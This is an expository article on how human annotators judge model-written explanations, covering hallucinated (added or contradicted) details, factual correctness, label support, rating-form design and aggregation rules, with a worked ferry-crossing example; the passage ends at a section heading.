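# How people rate model-written explanations: hallucinated details, factual correctness and faithfulness to the final label

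## What is rated, by whom, and with what questions

A model-written explanation is free text in which a language model justifies a conclusion, either its own or one that a researcher has supplied. Researchers mostly use human annotators to judge these explanations. An annotator reads the explanation alongside the material it concerns and fills in a short form. Three questions recur, in varying words: does each statement appear in the material the model was given, is each statement true, and does the explanation support the conclusion?

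Suppose a model receives the text "The ferry left Oban at 9:00 with 40 passengers and reached Mull at 9:50", along with the claim that the crossing took under an hour. The model outputs the conclusion "supported" and the explanation "9:00 to 9:50 is 50 minutes". The text about the ferry is the *source*, and the conclusion is the *label*. A *detail* is any statement in an explanation that a reader can check on its own. Many papers use "rationale" for explanation, and *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) uses the two words interchangeably. "Chain of thought" is the usual name for text that a model writes before it answers.

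### The tasks

In natural language inference, the source is a short text called the premise, and the model classifies how a second sentence, the hypothesis, relates to it. The label is *entailment* if the hypothesis is true given the premise, *contradiction* if it is false given the premise, and *neutral* if the premise does not settle the matter. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) presents SNLI, a dataset of 570,152 sentence pairs. Crowd workers saw the caption of a photo and wrote a new caption for each label, which the instructions described in plainer words as definitely true of the photo, might be true, or definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as a definitely true caption.

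Workers could use what they knew about the world, so a good explanation can include a detail that isn't in the caption, such as the fact that dogs are animals. The labels are also less reliable than they may seem. For about a tenth of the pairs, Bowman and colleagues collected four more votes and made the label chosen by at least three of the five people the official or "gold" label. All five agreed on 58% of those pairs.

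Fact-checking is set up the same way, with a claim in place of the hypothesis and evidence in place of the premise, but the material is messier. The usual labels are "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". In *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) tested models on 19 datasets of these related kinds. The premises average 10 words in SICK, an inference dataset, and 247 words in SciFact, which pairs claims with scientific articles. Checking an explanation therefore usually means reading far more text in SciFact than in SICK. In reading comprehension, the source is a passage and the label is the answer to a question about it.

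Commonsense questions usually come with a list of answer options but no source text. One item that Sun and colleagues discuss asks where to find a monkey in the wild, with the options zoo, barrel, research laboratory, captivity and Thailand. A useful explanation has to bring in outside knowledge, so raters have little source material to check it against and mainly judge whether it is true.

### Explanation first or label first

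*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) compares label-first and explanation-first models. The label-first model chose a label and then wrote an explanation conditioned on it. In the explanation-first version, one network wrote an explanation and a separate network picked the label from that explanation alone. The explanation-first version had slightly lower label accuracy (81.59% against 83.96%), but the researchers graded more of its explanations as correct (49.8% against 34.68%). The comparison is not quite even, because they had tuned the label-first model for label accuracy only. *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019) calls the explanation-first order "reasoning" and the label-first order "rationalization".

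In another setup, the model never chooses a label. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3, a language model from 2020, the correct answer and had it write only the explanation. The annotator's form can look the same in all these setups, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which one produced the text.

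### Three collections of human explanations

Much of this work relies on three datasets of explanations written by people rather than models. These reference texts are called *gold explanations*, though some are not as good as the name suggests.

The first was e-SNLI, for which Camburu and colleagues showed workers a premise, a hypothesis and the label, and asked them to highlight the words that mattered and then write an explanation using at least half of those words. To explain why a person holding a stick contradicts a person walking away empty-handed, one worker wrote, "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." The researchers graded 1,000 of the explanations and found an error rate of 9.62% overall and 19.55% for entailment, where workers tended to give only part of the justification or repeat the premise.

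CoS-E followed in 2019, with explanations for commonsense questions. Rajani and colleagues collected one per question and checked them automatically for length and copying, but many uninformative ones passed. In the Sun study, one author sorted all 1,221 explanations in a later version's development set by hand and found that 88.45% added no background knowledge. One reads, in full, "This word is most relevant".

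Aggarwal and colleagues published ECQA in 2021 to fix flaws in CoS-E. Its explanations cover why the correct option is right and why each of the others is wrong. Sun and colleagues had annotators compare the two collections on 120 questions, and the annotators found useful background knowledge in 85.8% of the ECQA explanations and 30.0% of the CoS-E explanations.

### Why researchers ask people

A quick way to score an explanation is to measure its overlap with a gold one. BLEU counts shared runs of words. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words, so it can also match synonyms. Both can score a wrong explanation above a correct one. Suppose the gold explanation for the ferry claim is "The ferry left at 9:00 and arrived at 9:50, which is 50 minutes". Changing the last figure to 90 makes the explanation wrong but leaves nearly every run of words intact. "It took less than an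 hour" is correct but shares almost no words with the gold explanation.

Camburu and colleagues dropped BLEU as unreliable and relied on human grading. Their label-first model scored 22.40 on BLEU, almost the same as the 22.51 that a third human explanation scored against two others for the same item. Yet when the researchers read the model's explanations themselves, they found only about a third correct.

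Later papers also found limited agreement between automatic metrics and human ratings. *e-ViL* (2021), a benchmark for explanations of answers about images, compares ten automatic metrics with human scores on 3,566 explanations. The highest rank correlation over all the data was 0.293, for BERTScore, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. In *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (2022), BLEU and BERTScore tracked human votes on grammar for ECQA questions but disagreed with them on whether an explanation was sufficient and concise, roughly as one would expect of metrics that measure wording.

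Overlap metrics are still in use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), for example, uses overlap as a sign of *plausibility*, or how convincing an explanation seems to a reader. Human checks are often small. According to *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023), papers that use e-SNLI typically compare 50 to 100 explanations by hand. The survey *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2021) recommends some human evaluation in all such work, even if only on a sample.

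### The parts of a rating form

**What the annotator sees.** Yang and colleagues showed the premise, the hypothesis, the gold label and the explanation, and used only items on which the model had chosen the right label. Wiegreffe and colleagues had workers judge the explanation alone, for truth and grammar, before showing them the question and the gold answer. Workers were told to treat that answer as correct even if they disagreed, because in pilots the researchers had noticed themselves marking down explanations for labels they disputed. In *e-ViL*, annotators had to solve the task first, and the researchers discarded the ratings of anyone who got it wrong.

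All these designs keep disagreements about the label out of the ratings. However, Wiegreffe and colleagues warn that rating only the items a model got right may overestimate the quality of its explanations. They supplied the gold label partly to avoid selecting items this way.

*Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?* (2021) describes earlier human evaluations in its area as limited to whether the label or the explanation was correct. Yang and colleagues used two questions. They asked "does the Explanation justify the given Relationship" and gave raters a checklist of shortcomings that included insufficient justification, triviality and "hallucinated content", defined as content not present in the premise. Wiegreffe and colleagues used six questions, covering truth, grammar, new information, relevance to the answer, amount of information and overall acceptability.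 *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility* (Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues, 2022) used five.

These forms differ in how they treat added information. Wiegreffe and colleagues wanted explanations to provide facts or reasoning not stated in the question and answer, since an explanation that only restates them is empty. Yang and colleagues' checklist treats a fact absent from the premise as a defect, so the same sentence could count for an explanation on one form and against it on the other. Neither group is mistaken, because the first form was for commonsense questions and the second for tasks with a source, but the difference makes their scores hard to compare.

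**Answer options.** Yes-or-no questions are common. Yang and colleagues offered yes, weakly yes, weakly no and no. *Characterizing Large Language Models as Rationalizers of Knowledge-intensive Tasks* (Mishra, Rahman and colleagues, 2023) used seven-point scales for qualities such as factuality and sufficiency. Some forms also let annotators decline to answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues included "need more information to judge" in their truth question, and Sun and colleagues included "cannot tell" in one task.

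Studies commonly use three annotators per item. Most annotators are crowd workers, whom researchers recruit through paid-task websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. Yang and colleagues used 468 crowd workers to rate 1,560 explanations. Wiegreffe and colleagues paid $15 an hour and set an entrance exam. On its first run, 17 people scored between 5 and 14 out of 18 against the researchers' own answers, with a median of 11, which suggests that the questions are hard even for willing workers. In other studies the researchers rate the explanations themselves, as Camburu and colleagues did, and as Kunz and colleagues did with three raters who knew the tasks.

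Studies combine annotators' answers in different ways. Yang and colleagues scored their four options 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 and took the mean of three people's scores. This mean can hide disagreement, because two "yes" answers and one "no" give 0.67, the same as three "weakly yes" answers. Sun and colleagues took the majority vote. Wiegreffe and colleagues counted an explanation as acceptable only if all three annotators accepted it, and 46.3% of GPT-3's explanations for commonsense questions passed. If two votes out of three had been enough, the figure would have been 77.9%. Such percentages are therefore hard to interpret without the counting rule.

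### Five explanations of one ferry crossing

The ferry claim, with the label "supported", can carry five different explanations:

- (a) "9:00 to 9:50 is 50 minutes."
- (b) The same, plus "Mull is a Scottish island."
- (c) The same as (a), plus "There were 60 passengers."
- (d) "The crossing took 50 minutes, so the claim is refuted."
- (e) The same as (a), plus "The captain was in a hurry."

The table assumes that the source is an accurate record of the crossing.

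| Explanation | Is every detail in the source? | Is every detail true? | Does it support the label "supported"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) 50 minutes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (b) plus Scottish island | No, added | Yes | Yes |
| (c) plus 60 passengers | No, contradicted | No | Yes |
| (d) 50 minutes, so refuted | Yes | Yes | No |
| (e) plus captain in a hurry | No, added | Don't know | Yes |

A *hallucinated detail* is one that the source does not support. It can be an *added detail*, which the source does not mention (the Scottish island), or a *contradicted detail*, which conflicts with the source (the 60 passengers). The literature calls these "extrinsic" and "intrinsic" hallucinations, respectively. A single checkbox for content not present in the source would group (b), (c) and (e) together, although (b) is true, (c) is false and nobody can check the addition in (e).

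The verdict on (d) depends on treating "50 minutes" as the detail and "refuted" as the conclusion drawn from it. The detail is true and appears in the source, so an annotator who answered only the first two questions would give (d) full marks.

### Three meanings of "faithful"

The word "faithful" is confusing in this literature because authors use it for three different relations. In work on summarization it usually means fidelity to a source text, and Kunz and colleagues use it this way when they mention models "hallucinating unfaithful content". Their paper also uses it for an explanation that reflects how the model actually reached its decision, as does *e-ViL*. Mishra and colleagues use "faithful rationalization" for an explanation that argues for the model's predicted answer, even if that answer is wrong. Ye and Durrett (2022) measured something close to this third sense and called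 it "consistency".

An explanation has *fidelity to the source* if it contains no hallucinated details. *Factual correctness* means that a detail is true of the world, whatever the source contains. *Label support* means that the label follows from the explanation as a reader understands it, and "faithful to the final label" is used here only in this sense. *Process faithfulness* means that the explanation reports what actually led the model to its label. The table has no column for process faithfulness because annotators who see only the source, the label and the explanation cannot judge it. Explanation (a) gets a yes in every column, but the model might still have answered "supported" only because most short claims in its training data were true.

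## Hallucinated details: does each statement appear in the source?

Explanations rarely copy their source word for word, so annotators need a test of support that allows for rewording. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) suggests putting "According to the source" in front of a statement and asking whether the result is accurate. If the source gives 9:00 as the ferry's departure time from Oban but doesn't indicate that Mull is a Scottish island, "The ferry left Oban at 9:00" passes and "Mull is a Scottish island" fails, even though it is true.

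Under their formal definition, a statement *s* is *attributable* to *P*, the relevant parts of a source, if a generic hearer would affirm "According to *P*, *s*" with a chosen level of confidence. Researchers choose that level, so strict and lenient studies can both follow the definition. The statement also has to make sense on its own. Nobody can check "He was 25 years old" without knowing who "he" is and what moment the sentence refers to. Annotators therefore judge a statement's full meaning in context, for example that George Harrison was 25 when his first solo album came out.

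A detail that fails the test is either contradicted or added. It is contradicted if it and the source can't both be true, and added if they can. The source says the ferry carried 40 passengers, so "60 passengers" is contradicted. The statement that the captain was in a hurry is added, because it could be true along with everything in the source. These are again the relations of natural language inference, with the source as the premise and the detail as the hypothesis.

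### The study behind the two kinds

The split comes from work on summaries. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) took 500 random BBC news articles and collected five one-sentence summaries of each, four from models and one from the journalist. Three trained annotators compared each of the 2,500 summaries with its article, marked every span, or run of words, that the article did not support, and labelled it intrinsic or extrinsic. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the article did not count as hallucinations.

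Maynez and colleagues use "intrinsic" slightly more broadly than "contradicted", to cover any span that uses material from the article but misrepresents it. For example, one model wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" about an article that mentions both Khan and the office of mayor but does not confirm that Khan had held it. They class this error as intrinsic even though the article does not contradict it. An extrinsic span adds material from outside the article, such as the year 2016 when the article never gives the year. Later papers often define "intrinsic" as inconsistent with the source, so their counts are not exactly comparable with the 2020 ones.

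The researchers counted a summary as hallucinated only if all three annotators had marked at least one of the same words. By that rule, 17% to 20% of each model's summaries contained an intrinsic hallucination and 63% to 72% contained an extrinsic one. For the journalists' own summaries, the rates were 7.4% and 73.1%. The last figure is high because the dataset uses each article's introductory sentence as its summary, and journalists put facts there that they do not repeat further down. An added detail is therefore not necessarily false, but even for the best model, over 90% of the hallucinations were.

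When annotators sorted words into faithful, intrinsic and extrinsic, their agreement beyond chance (Fleiss' kappa) was between 0.67 and 0.73, conventionally called "substantial". When they judged whether a hallucinated summary was true, it was between 0.88 and 0.91, or "almost perfect". They may have agreed more on truth because they could look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, whereas to judge support they had to choose where each hallucination began and ended and which kind it was.

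These error rates are out of date because the models predate GPT-3. Three years later, in *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, Pu, Gao and Wan (2023) had annotators look for hallucinated sentences in summaries by GPT-4 and by people, with 50 source texts for each of five tasks. When the source was a set of several news articles, the annotators found 5 hallucinated sentences in GPT-4's summaries and 62 in the human ones. In cross-lingual summaries, they found 16 in GPT-4's and 15 in the human ones. GPT-4 is also an old model now, but researchers still use the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations.

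### The annotator's procedure

Suppose an annotator has to check this explanation of the ferry claim: "The ferry left at 9:00 with 60 passengers. It arrived at 9:50, so the crossing took 50 minutes." The number and order of steps vary between studies, but a careful check combines four steps.

1. **Read the explanation without the source.** Rashkin and colleagues hid the source at first and asked only whether all the information was understandable. They found this crucial, because annotators who can see the source tend to use it to repair vague wording. Here "it" plainly means the ferry, so the explanation passes.
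2. **Divide it into details.** There are four: the ferry left at 9:00, it carried 60 passengers, it arrived at 9:50, and the crossing took 50 minutes. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, had a language model draft such lists for biographies. People then corrected the lists, and a different group of people judged the items.
3. **Find the matching passage.** In guidelines by Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, annotators highlight the fewest phrases that show a sentence to be supported or contradicted. The guidelines warn them not to rely on quotes that someone else has already highlighted, since these may miss something in the full article.
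4. **Decide.** The source has 40 passengers, so "60 passengers" is contradicted. It gives both times, and the 50 minutes follow from them.

The third step takes most of the effort when the source is long. Experienced annotators in the Rashkin study took about 73 seconds to rate an answer in a conversation and 264 seconds to rate a summary of a news article. Confirming that a detail was added is especially slow, because the annotator has to be sure that no passage supports it. Min and colleagues re-examined 30 facts that annotators had marked as unsupported and found that 10% of the marks were mistakes, typically because the supporting information was not on the person's own Wikipedia page. In one case it was on the page of a newspaper the person had worked for.

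Under both the Rashkin and the Chen guidelines, annotators also have to ignore whether the source itself is right. If the source wrongly puts Mull in Wales, an explanation that repeats the error is still supported. Clumsy wording and irrelevance do not count against an explanation either.

### How large a piece to judge

Researchers disagree about how much text should receive one verdict. The choice has a large effect on the score, as the ferry explanation shows:

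| Unit of judgement | Verdict | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Span | "60 passengers" is unsupported | 1 bad span in 18 words |
| Atomic claim | 3 of 4 details supported | 75% |
| Sentence | 1 of 2 sentences supported | 50% |
| Whole text | Not fully supported | 0% |

Rashkin and colleagues rated each response as a whole. They asked five annotators whether all of its information was fully supported by the source, and used the majority answer. They did this partly because statements that are each accurate can be wrong in combination. For example, "The ferry reached Mull and then left Oban" contains two events from the source in the wrong order. A simple check suggests that the question measures what it should. When a question-answering model could read the relevant document, annotators found 87% to 88% of its understandable answers fully supported, compared with 22% to 25% when the researchers withheld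 the document. The drawback of the method is that a response with one unsupported detail gets the same rating as a response with ten.

**Atomic claim.** Min and colleagues split texts into *atomic facts*, short statements that each contain one piece of information. They did so because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. A "partly supported" label would cover such sentences, but annotators may disagree about what counts as partial, a problem that *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, also cites as a reason for splitting. If a text *y* contains the atomic facts *A* and the source is *C*, its score is

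$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C],$$

which is the share of its facts that the source supports. A model's score is the average over all the texts it writes, leaving out prompts that it declines to answer.

For biographies checked against Wikipedia, two annotators agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels, depending on the model. The method assumes that nobody could dispute whether a fact is supported, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict or repeat itself. Biographies were chosen because they mostly satisfy these assumptions. Explanations satisfy them less well. A wrong arrival time would ruin an argument about how long the crossing took, while a wrong number of passengers would not affect it, but the formula gives both errors the same weight. Splitting an explanation into separate statements can also remove the links between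 them. If a "so" or "because" is left out of the list, nobody checks the inference it marked.

An explanation can also score well by saying little. One that only repeats a single line of the source gets 100%. Min and colleagues acknowledge that the score measures precision, not how much a text leaves out.

In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up documents and gives them to a model along with the user's request. They collected 17,790 responses from six models, and two annotators independently marked the hallucinated spans in each. The annotators matched on 91.8% of responses but only 78.8% of spans, and a third review settled the larger differences. Marking spans shows an editor exactly what to fix, but it is harder to agree on, since two people can agree that a response contains a hallucination and still disagree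 about where it starts or whether a second phrase is also wrong. The 91.8% is less impressive than it sounds, because 43% of the responses contained a hallucination and two people guessing at that rate would match about half the time.

Niu and colleagues sorted spans into conflicts and baseless information, and labelled each one evident or subtle. The two categories correspond roughly to contradicted and added details. Even the "evident" cases require close reading. In one source, 3D ultrasounds work best between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy, but the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. A model recommended weeks 20 to 32 "for the best pictures", which counts as an evident conflict. Baseless information was much more common than conflict, as extrinsic hallucinations had been in the 2020 summaries.

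### Four labels and up to six annotators

Judging by the sentence is a compromise, since it requires no list of claims and no exact boundaries. Chen and colleagues, mostly at Amazon, used it for TRIVIA+, a set of 3,224 model answers to questions about a source text. The sources average 9,300 characters, and the longest has 94,000. Each sentence of an answer gets one of four labels:

- *Supported*: the article backs the sentence.
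- *Contradicted*: the sentence directly conflicts with the article.
- *Not mentioned*: the article neither confirms nor refutes it.
- *Supplementary*: the sentence does not bear on the question, as in "The answer is based on my understanding of the article".

The name of the last label, "supplementary", is misleading. It covers remarks a model makes about itself before or after an explanation, which count as faithful. Annotators label a true background fact that helps to answer the question "not mentioned", so it counts as a hallucination. If several labels fit equally well, annotators choose "contradicted" first, then "not mentioned", then "supported".

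The researchers gave 18 fluent English speakers two rounds of training, with feedback on systematic errors. Afterwards, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and when two agreed, their shared answer was right 89% of the time. If there were only two labels and mistakes were independent, two agreeing annotators would be right in 0.77² / (0.77² + 0.23²), or about 92%, of cases. With four labels the figure should be higher still, because two annotators who are both wrong are less likely to choose the same label. The lower observed figure suggests that annotators tend to make mistakes on the same sentences, so adding annotators helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent.

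In the first round, Chen and colleagues had two people label each item. If the two disagreed, two more labelled it, and if there was still no majority of three out of four, a final two did. For the remaining two thirds of the data, the researchers dropped several weak annotators and had three people label every item. Agreement was still modest, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.46 on items with three independent votes, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty and ambiguity of the material.

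An answer gets the worst label given to any of its sentences. In one example, the source supports the first and third sentences of an answer about the Battle of Gettysburg, but the second gives a figure of over 50,000 casualties that is not in the source, so the whole answer is labeled unfaithful. This rule is standard in the field, but it penalizes long explanations. If annotators independently rejected 5% of supported sentences by mistake, a fully supported ten-sentence explanation would be labeled unfaithful 40% of the time. Comparisons between a terse model and a wordy one should account for length.

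### Recovering hidden citations

Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2025), in *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*, tested whether readers could restore a missing citation, which should be possible if the sentence is based on the cited passage. They gave models a claim, a verdict such as "false" and numbered evidence passages, and had them write explanations that cited the passages by number. The researchers then picked one passage at random and removed its number wherever it appeared in the explanation. Annotators had to highlight every sentence that should cite that passage, which might be several sentences or none.

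Precision is the share of the annotator's chosen sentences that had originally carried the citation, and recall is the share of the originally citing sentences that the annotator found. The final score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If two sentences cite passage 9 and the annotator picks one of them and one wrong sentence, all three numbers are 0.5. The study covered 100 claims, with five crowd workers for each. GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.74, when it had also chosen which evidence to use. Its score varied widely from claim to claim, with a spread of 0.31. Llama 2 scored 0.49. Both models are from 2023.

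Annotators read each sentence within the full explanation, so nobody has to rewrite it to stand alone, and an inattentive annotator can't pass by answering "yes" to everything. But the method tests whether citations are in the right place, not whether the source supports every detail. Most readers would match "The ferry carried 60 passengers" to the passage that gives the number as 40, so an explanation could score 1.0 and still contain contradicted details. A low score is also ambiguous, because the annotator may have missed a good citation or because two passages may contain the same information. Xing and colleagues note that the method does not assess truth.

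### Hard cases

Paraphrase is the easiest case. A paraphrase is supported if it doesn't change the strength or precision of what the source says. Under the Chen guidelines, the statement that a company "handles fulfillment logistics" is supported by a source that says the company will pick, pack and ship products. Niu and colleagues count a swapped word as a subtle conflict if it implies a different severity, as "stranded" would for a ferry that was only delayed. Under the Rashkin guidelines, "the subway was first opened in late 1904" fails if the source gives only 1904.

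Arithmetic on numbers in the source generally counts as supported. The Chen guidelines allow figures that the annotator can derive mathematically, and if the explanation gets the sum wrong, the source contradicts it. Some sums also need outside facts. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, the source lists three films with running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the statement says that the full *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The addition is right, but the annotator has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three times are for the theatrical edition. Rashkin and colleagues present this as a difficult judgement and do not decide whether the statement is supported.

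Annotators can disagree about whether a source supports a full name when it gives only the surname. One response named Ann Veneman as the winner of an award, but the document called her only "she" and "Veneman". Three of five annotators marked the response as not fully supported. When two of the researchers rated a sample, they were stricter than the annotators, and for conversational answers most of the disagreements over support concerned names of this kind. A rating form can prevent many of these disagreements by stating whether a surname is enough.

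Models and annotators sometimes treat a detail's absence from the source as evidence that it is false. In the RAGTruth data, some fields describing a restaurant were empty, and models wrote that the restaurant lacked those features. Niu and colleagues labelled this baseless information and gave it a separate tag. By contrast, in one part of their analysis, Min and colleagues classed a model's claim that *Cleopatra* was among the actress Julia Faye's notable films as a "page-level contradiction" because neither the film's Wikipedia page nor hers mentioned the other. Treating absence as contradiction is reasonable for an encyclopedia, which would probably list such a role, but it would be a poor rule for a one-line premise that omits nearly everything.

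Dates can make it hard to tell the two kinds of hallucination apart. In one example from the Chen guidelines, a web page from August 1, 2024 gives "today's" share price as 39.53, and an answer that gives the same price for August 8 is labeled contradicted. Strictly, the price could have been the same a week later, which would make it an added detail. The final score doesn't change, because both labels count as unfaithful, but a study that reports the two kinds separately would need a rule for such cases.

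It is harder to judge whether a source supports a cause that it only implies. Suppose the source reads "The wind rose at noon. The one o'clock ferry did not sail", and the explanation is "The ferry did not sail because of the wind". Most readers would infer this too. Rashkin and colleagues told annotators to apply their test strictly and assume nothing beyond what the text conveys, which counts against the causal claim. Under the Chen guidelines, annotators may draw conclusions by reasoning from the article, which might allow it. Niu and colleagues class inferred details and insights as subtle baseless information. The strict reading seems safer for explanations, because an event that follows another could have many other causes, and the cause is often what a reader wants to learn.

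The test handles commonsense knowledge poorly. For the SNLI caption "Two dogs are running through a field", "According to the caption, there are animals outdoors" sounds right, so the statement passes. "According to the caption, dogs are animals" sounds wrong because the caption doesn't say so, even though the first statement relies on dogs being animals. An explanation that leaves its reasoning unstated can therefore pass where one that spells it out would fail, even though people want explanations to spell out the reasoning.

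### May an explanation add background knowledge?

Maynez and colleagues argue that a summary may include information missing from the source if it is true and improves the summary. People draw on what they know when they summarize, and a good sports report reflects an understanding of the game. Human writing often fails a strict test of whether the source supports each statement. In one dataset of conversations based on Wikipedia, Rashkin and colleagues found that only 16% of the replies written by people were fully attributable to the source, largely because the writers had added their own thoughts and experiences.

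The case for allowing statements that aren't in the source is stronger for explanations than for summaries. A summary can be complete using only information from its source, but an explanation has to connect the source to a label, often through a fact stated in neither. Yang and colleagues' checklist, read literally, would penalize "dogs are animals" in an explanation of why the caption entails "There are animals outdoors".

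Niu and colleagues take the opposite position for retrieval systems. They count unsupported details as hallucinations even when these may be true, such as the name of a local police officer or the claim that a restaurant takes credit cards, because models often make mistakes when they supply detailed facts from memory, partly because that memory can be out of date. The 2020 finding that over 90% of hallucinations were false also supports this position, but it comes from much weaker models and is poor evidence about current ones. A better argument, which holds whatever the error rate, is that readers can check a supported detail against the source in front of them, but for an added one they have to search elsewhere or trust the model. In a medical case record, an added symptom is an invented fact about a patient, which general knowledge cannot justify.

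These positions conflict less than they appear to, because they mostly concern different kinds of knowledge. Under the Chen guidelines, annotators can look up general terms and concepts but not specific events, dates or people. In one example, an answer calls Pete Docter the chief creative officer of Pixar, but the article gives only the name Docter, so the label is "not mentioned". The same distinction works well for explanations. An explanation may need general knowledge, such as the fact that dogs are animals, but only a source could establish a particular fact like the captain's mood on this crossing. Some cases will still fall in between, such as a legal rule that applies in one country, and the rating form needs examples to settle them.

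If a form records contradicted and added details separately, researchers don't have to settle the whole dispute over what counts as a hallucination before annotation starts. Niu and colleagues added an "implicit true" tag to unsupported spans that might be correct, so anyone using the data can count them as hallucinations or leave them out. With a single "hallucinated content" checkbox, that choice is fixed in advance, and changing it later requires rereading the explanations.

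## Factual correctness: is each statement true?

A source can be wrong. Suppose the crew of the 9:00 ferry miscounted, and the boat carried 45 passengers, not the 40 in the record. An explanation that repeats "40 passengers" then matches its source exactly and is still false. A detail can also be true without appearing in the source. The table gives an example of each combination:

| | True | False |
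|---|---|---|
| **In the source** | "The ferry left Oban at 9:00." | "There were 40 passengers." (The crew miscounted.) |
| **Not in the source** | "Mull is a Scottish island." | "Mull is a Welsh island." |

The bottom row covers both added details and details that contradict the record. Even a contradicted detail can be true, for example "There were 45 passengers", which is correct although it conflicts with the record.

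Miscounts are rare, but facts often go out of date. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark that separates hallucination from factuality, gives time-sensitive knowledge as its example of text that is false but not hallucinated. An explanation that takes a prime minister's name from a five-year-old article may be faithful to the article but wrong today.

Some definitions leave out cases where the document contradicts world knowledge. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), which defines labels for summary sentences, assumes this never happens. That is reasonable for an encyclopedia article, but less so for fact-checking, where the evidence may include the rumour being checked.

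A model that notices an error in its source can correct it openly or silently. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) has labels for both kinds of correction in summaries of documents that contain a false claim, such as "2+2=5". A summary that says a study confirmed 2+2=4 corrects the error silently. The arithmetic is right, but the summary misrepresents the study. An open correction reports the claim as the document makes it and separately notes that it is mistaken. For the ferry, this could be "The record lists 40 passengers, but there were 45." The statement about the record is true whatever the real number was, so annotators need to know whether they are judging the record's figure or the report of it.

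Raters can score how faithful a text is to its source even when the source is false. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), models turned structured data into sentences, and a language model rated their faithfulness on a five-point scale. Replacing true data with false data lowered the average score by only 0.049, or by 0.177 when a second language model did the rating.

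### True but absent: the "factual hallucination"

In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) call a detail a *factual hallucination* if it is true but the source does not support it. In their example, a news article mentions only "Mr Juncker", and the summary calls him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. The title and first name are correct, but neither is in the article. "Hallucination" here means only that the source does not support the detail, although the word usually implies falsehood.

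Five annotators labelled 2,838 names, places, dates and numbers in 800 summaries of BBC articles. The articles supported 1,921 of these details, and another 55 misrepresented something in the article. The model had added the remaining 862, of which 441 (51%) were true and 421 were false or impossible to confirm.

Maynez and colleagues had found that over 90% of hallucinations were false in summaries from the same BBC collection. Their figure measures something different from Cao and colleagues' figure, because they judged the truth of each summary as a whole. A correct first name therefore counted as false if the summary also had a wrong date. Cao and colleagues judged each item separately and also used a different model.

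### Two rules behind one word

Many studies reduce all this to one verdict, "hallucinated" or "not hallucinated". Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, wrote out two rules that can produce it. They were studying answers to quiz-like questions, where the dataset supplies a short reference answer. Let *a* be the model's answer, *R* the reference, and *c* any claim in the answer. $R \models c$ means that the reference gives enough evidence for the claim, and $R \models \neg c$ means that the reference contradicts it. A value of 1 means "hallucinated":

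$$H_{\text{support}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if at least one } c \text{ in } a \text{ has } R \not\models c \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$H_{\text{truth}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if at least one } c \text{ in } a \text{ has } R \models \neg c \text{, or is specific and not true} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Under $H_{\text{support}}$, the *support rule*, one claim that the reference does not support is enough. Under $H_{\text{truth}}$, the *truth rule*, an answer counts as hallucinated only if the reference contradicts a claim or if a specific, checkable claim, such as a date, name or number, is false. Here is how the rules apply to the ferry explanations, with the ferry record as the reference and, for now, no miscount:

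| Explanation | Support rule | Truth rule |
|---|---|---|
| "9:00 to 9:50 is 50 minutes." | 0 | 0 |
| The same, plus "Mull is a Scottish island." | 1 | 0 |
| The same, plus "Mull is a Welsh island." | 1 | 1 |
| The same, plus "There were 60 passengers." | 1 | 1 |
| The same, plus "The captain was in a hurry." | 1 | 0 |

The rules give different results for the Scottish island, the case Valjakka and colleagues set out to study. The results also differ for the statement that the captain was in a hurry, which is less reassuring because nobody has shown it to be true. It passes the truth rule because a mood is not the kind of specific claim the rule covers. A 0 under the truth rule therefore means that the annotator found nothing false, which is weaker than finding everything true.

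If the crew did miscount and there were really 45 passengers, the truth rule gives two statements the wrong score. "There were 40 passengers" gets a 0 because "true" in the formula means "judged true under the annotation procedure", and that procedure starts from the reference. "There were 45 passengers" gets a 1 because any statement that conflicts with the reference does. This matters little for quiz questions with carefully checked answers, but it would matter for explanations based on unreliable evidence.

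### What happened when the criterion changed

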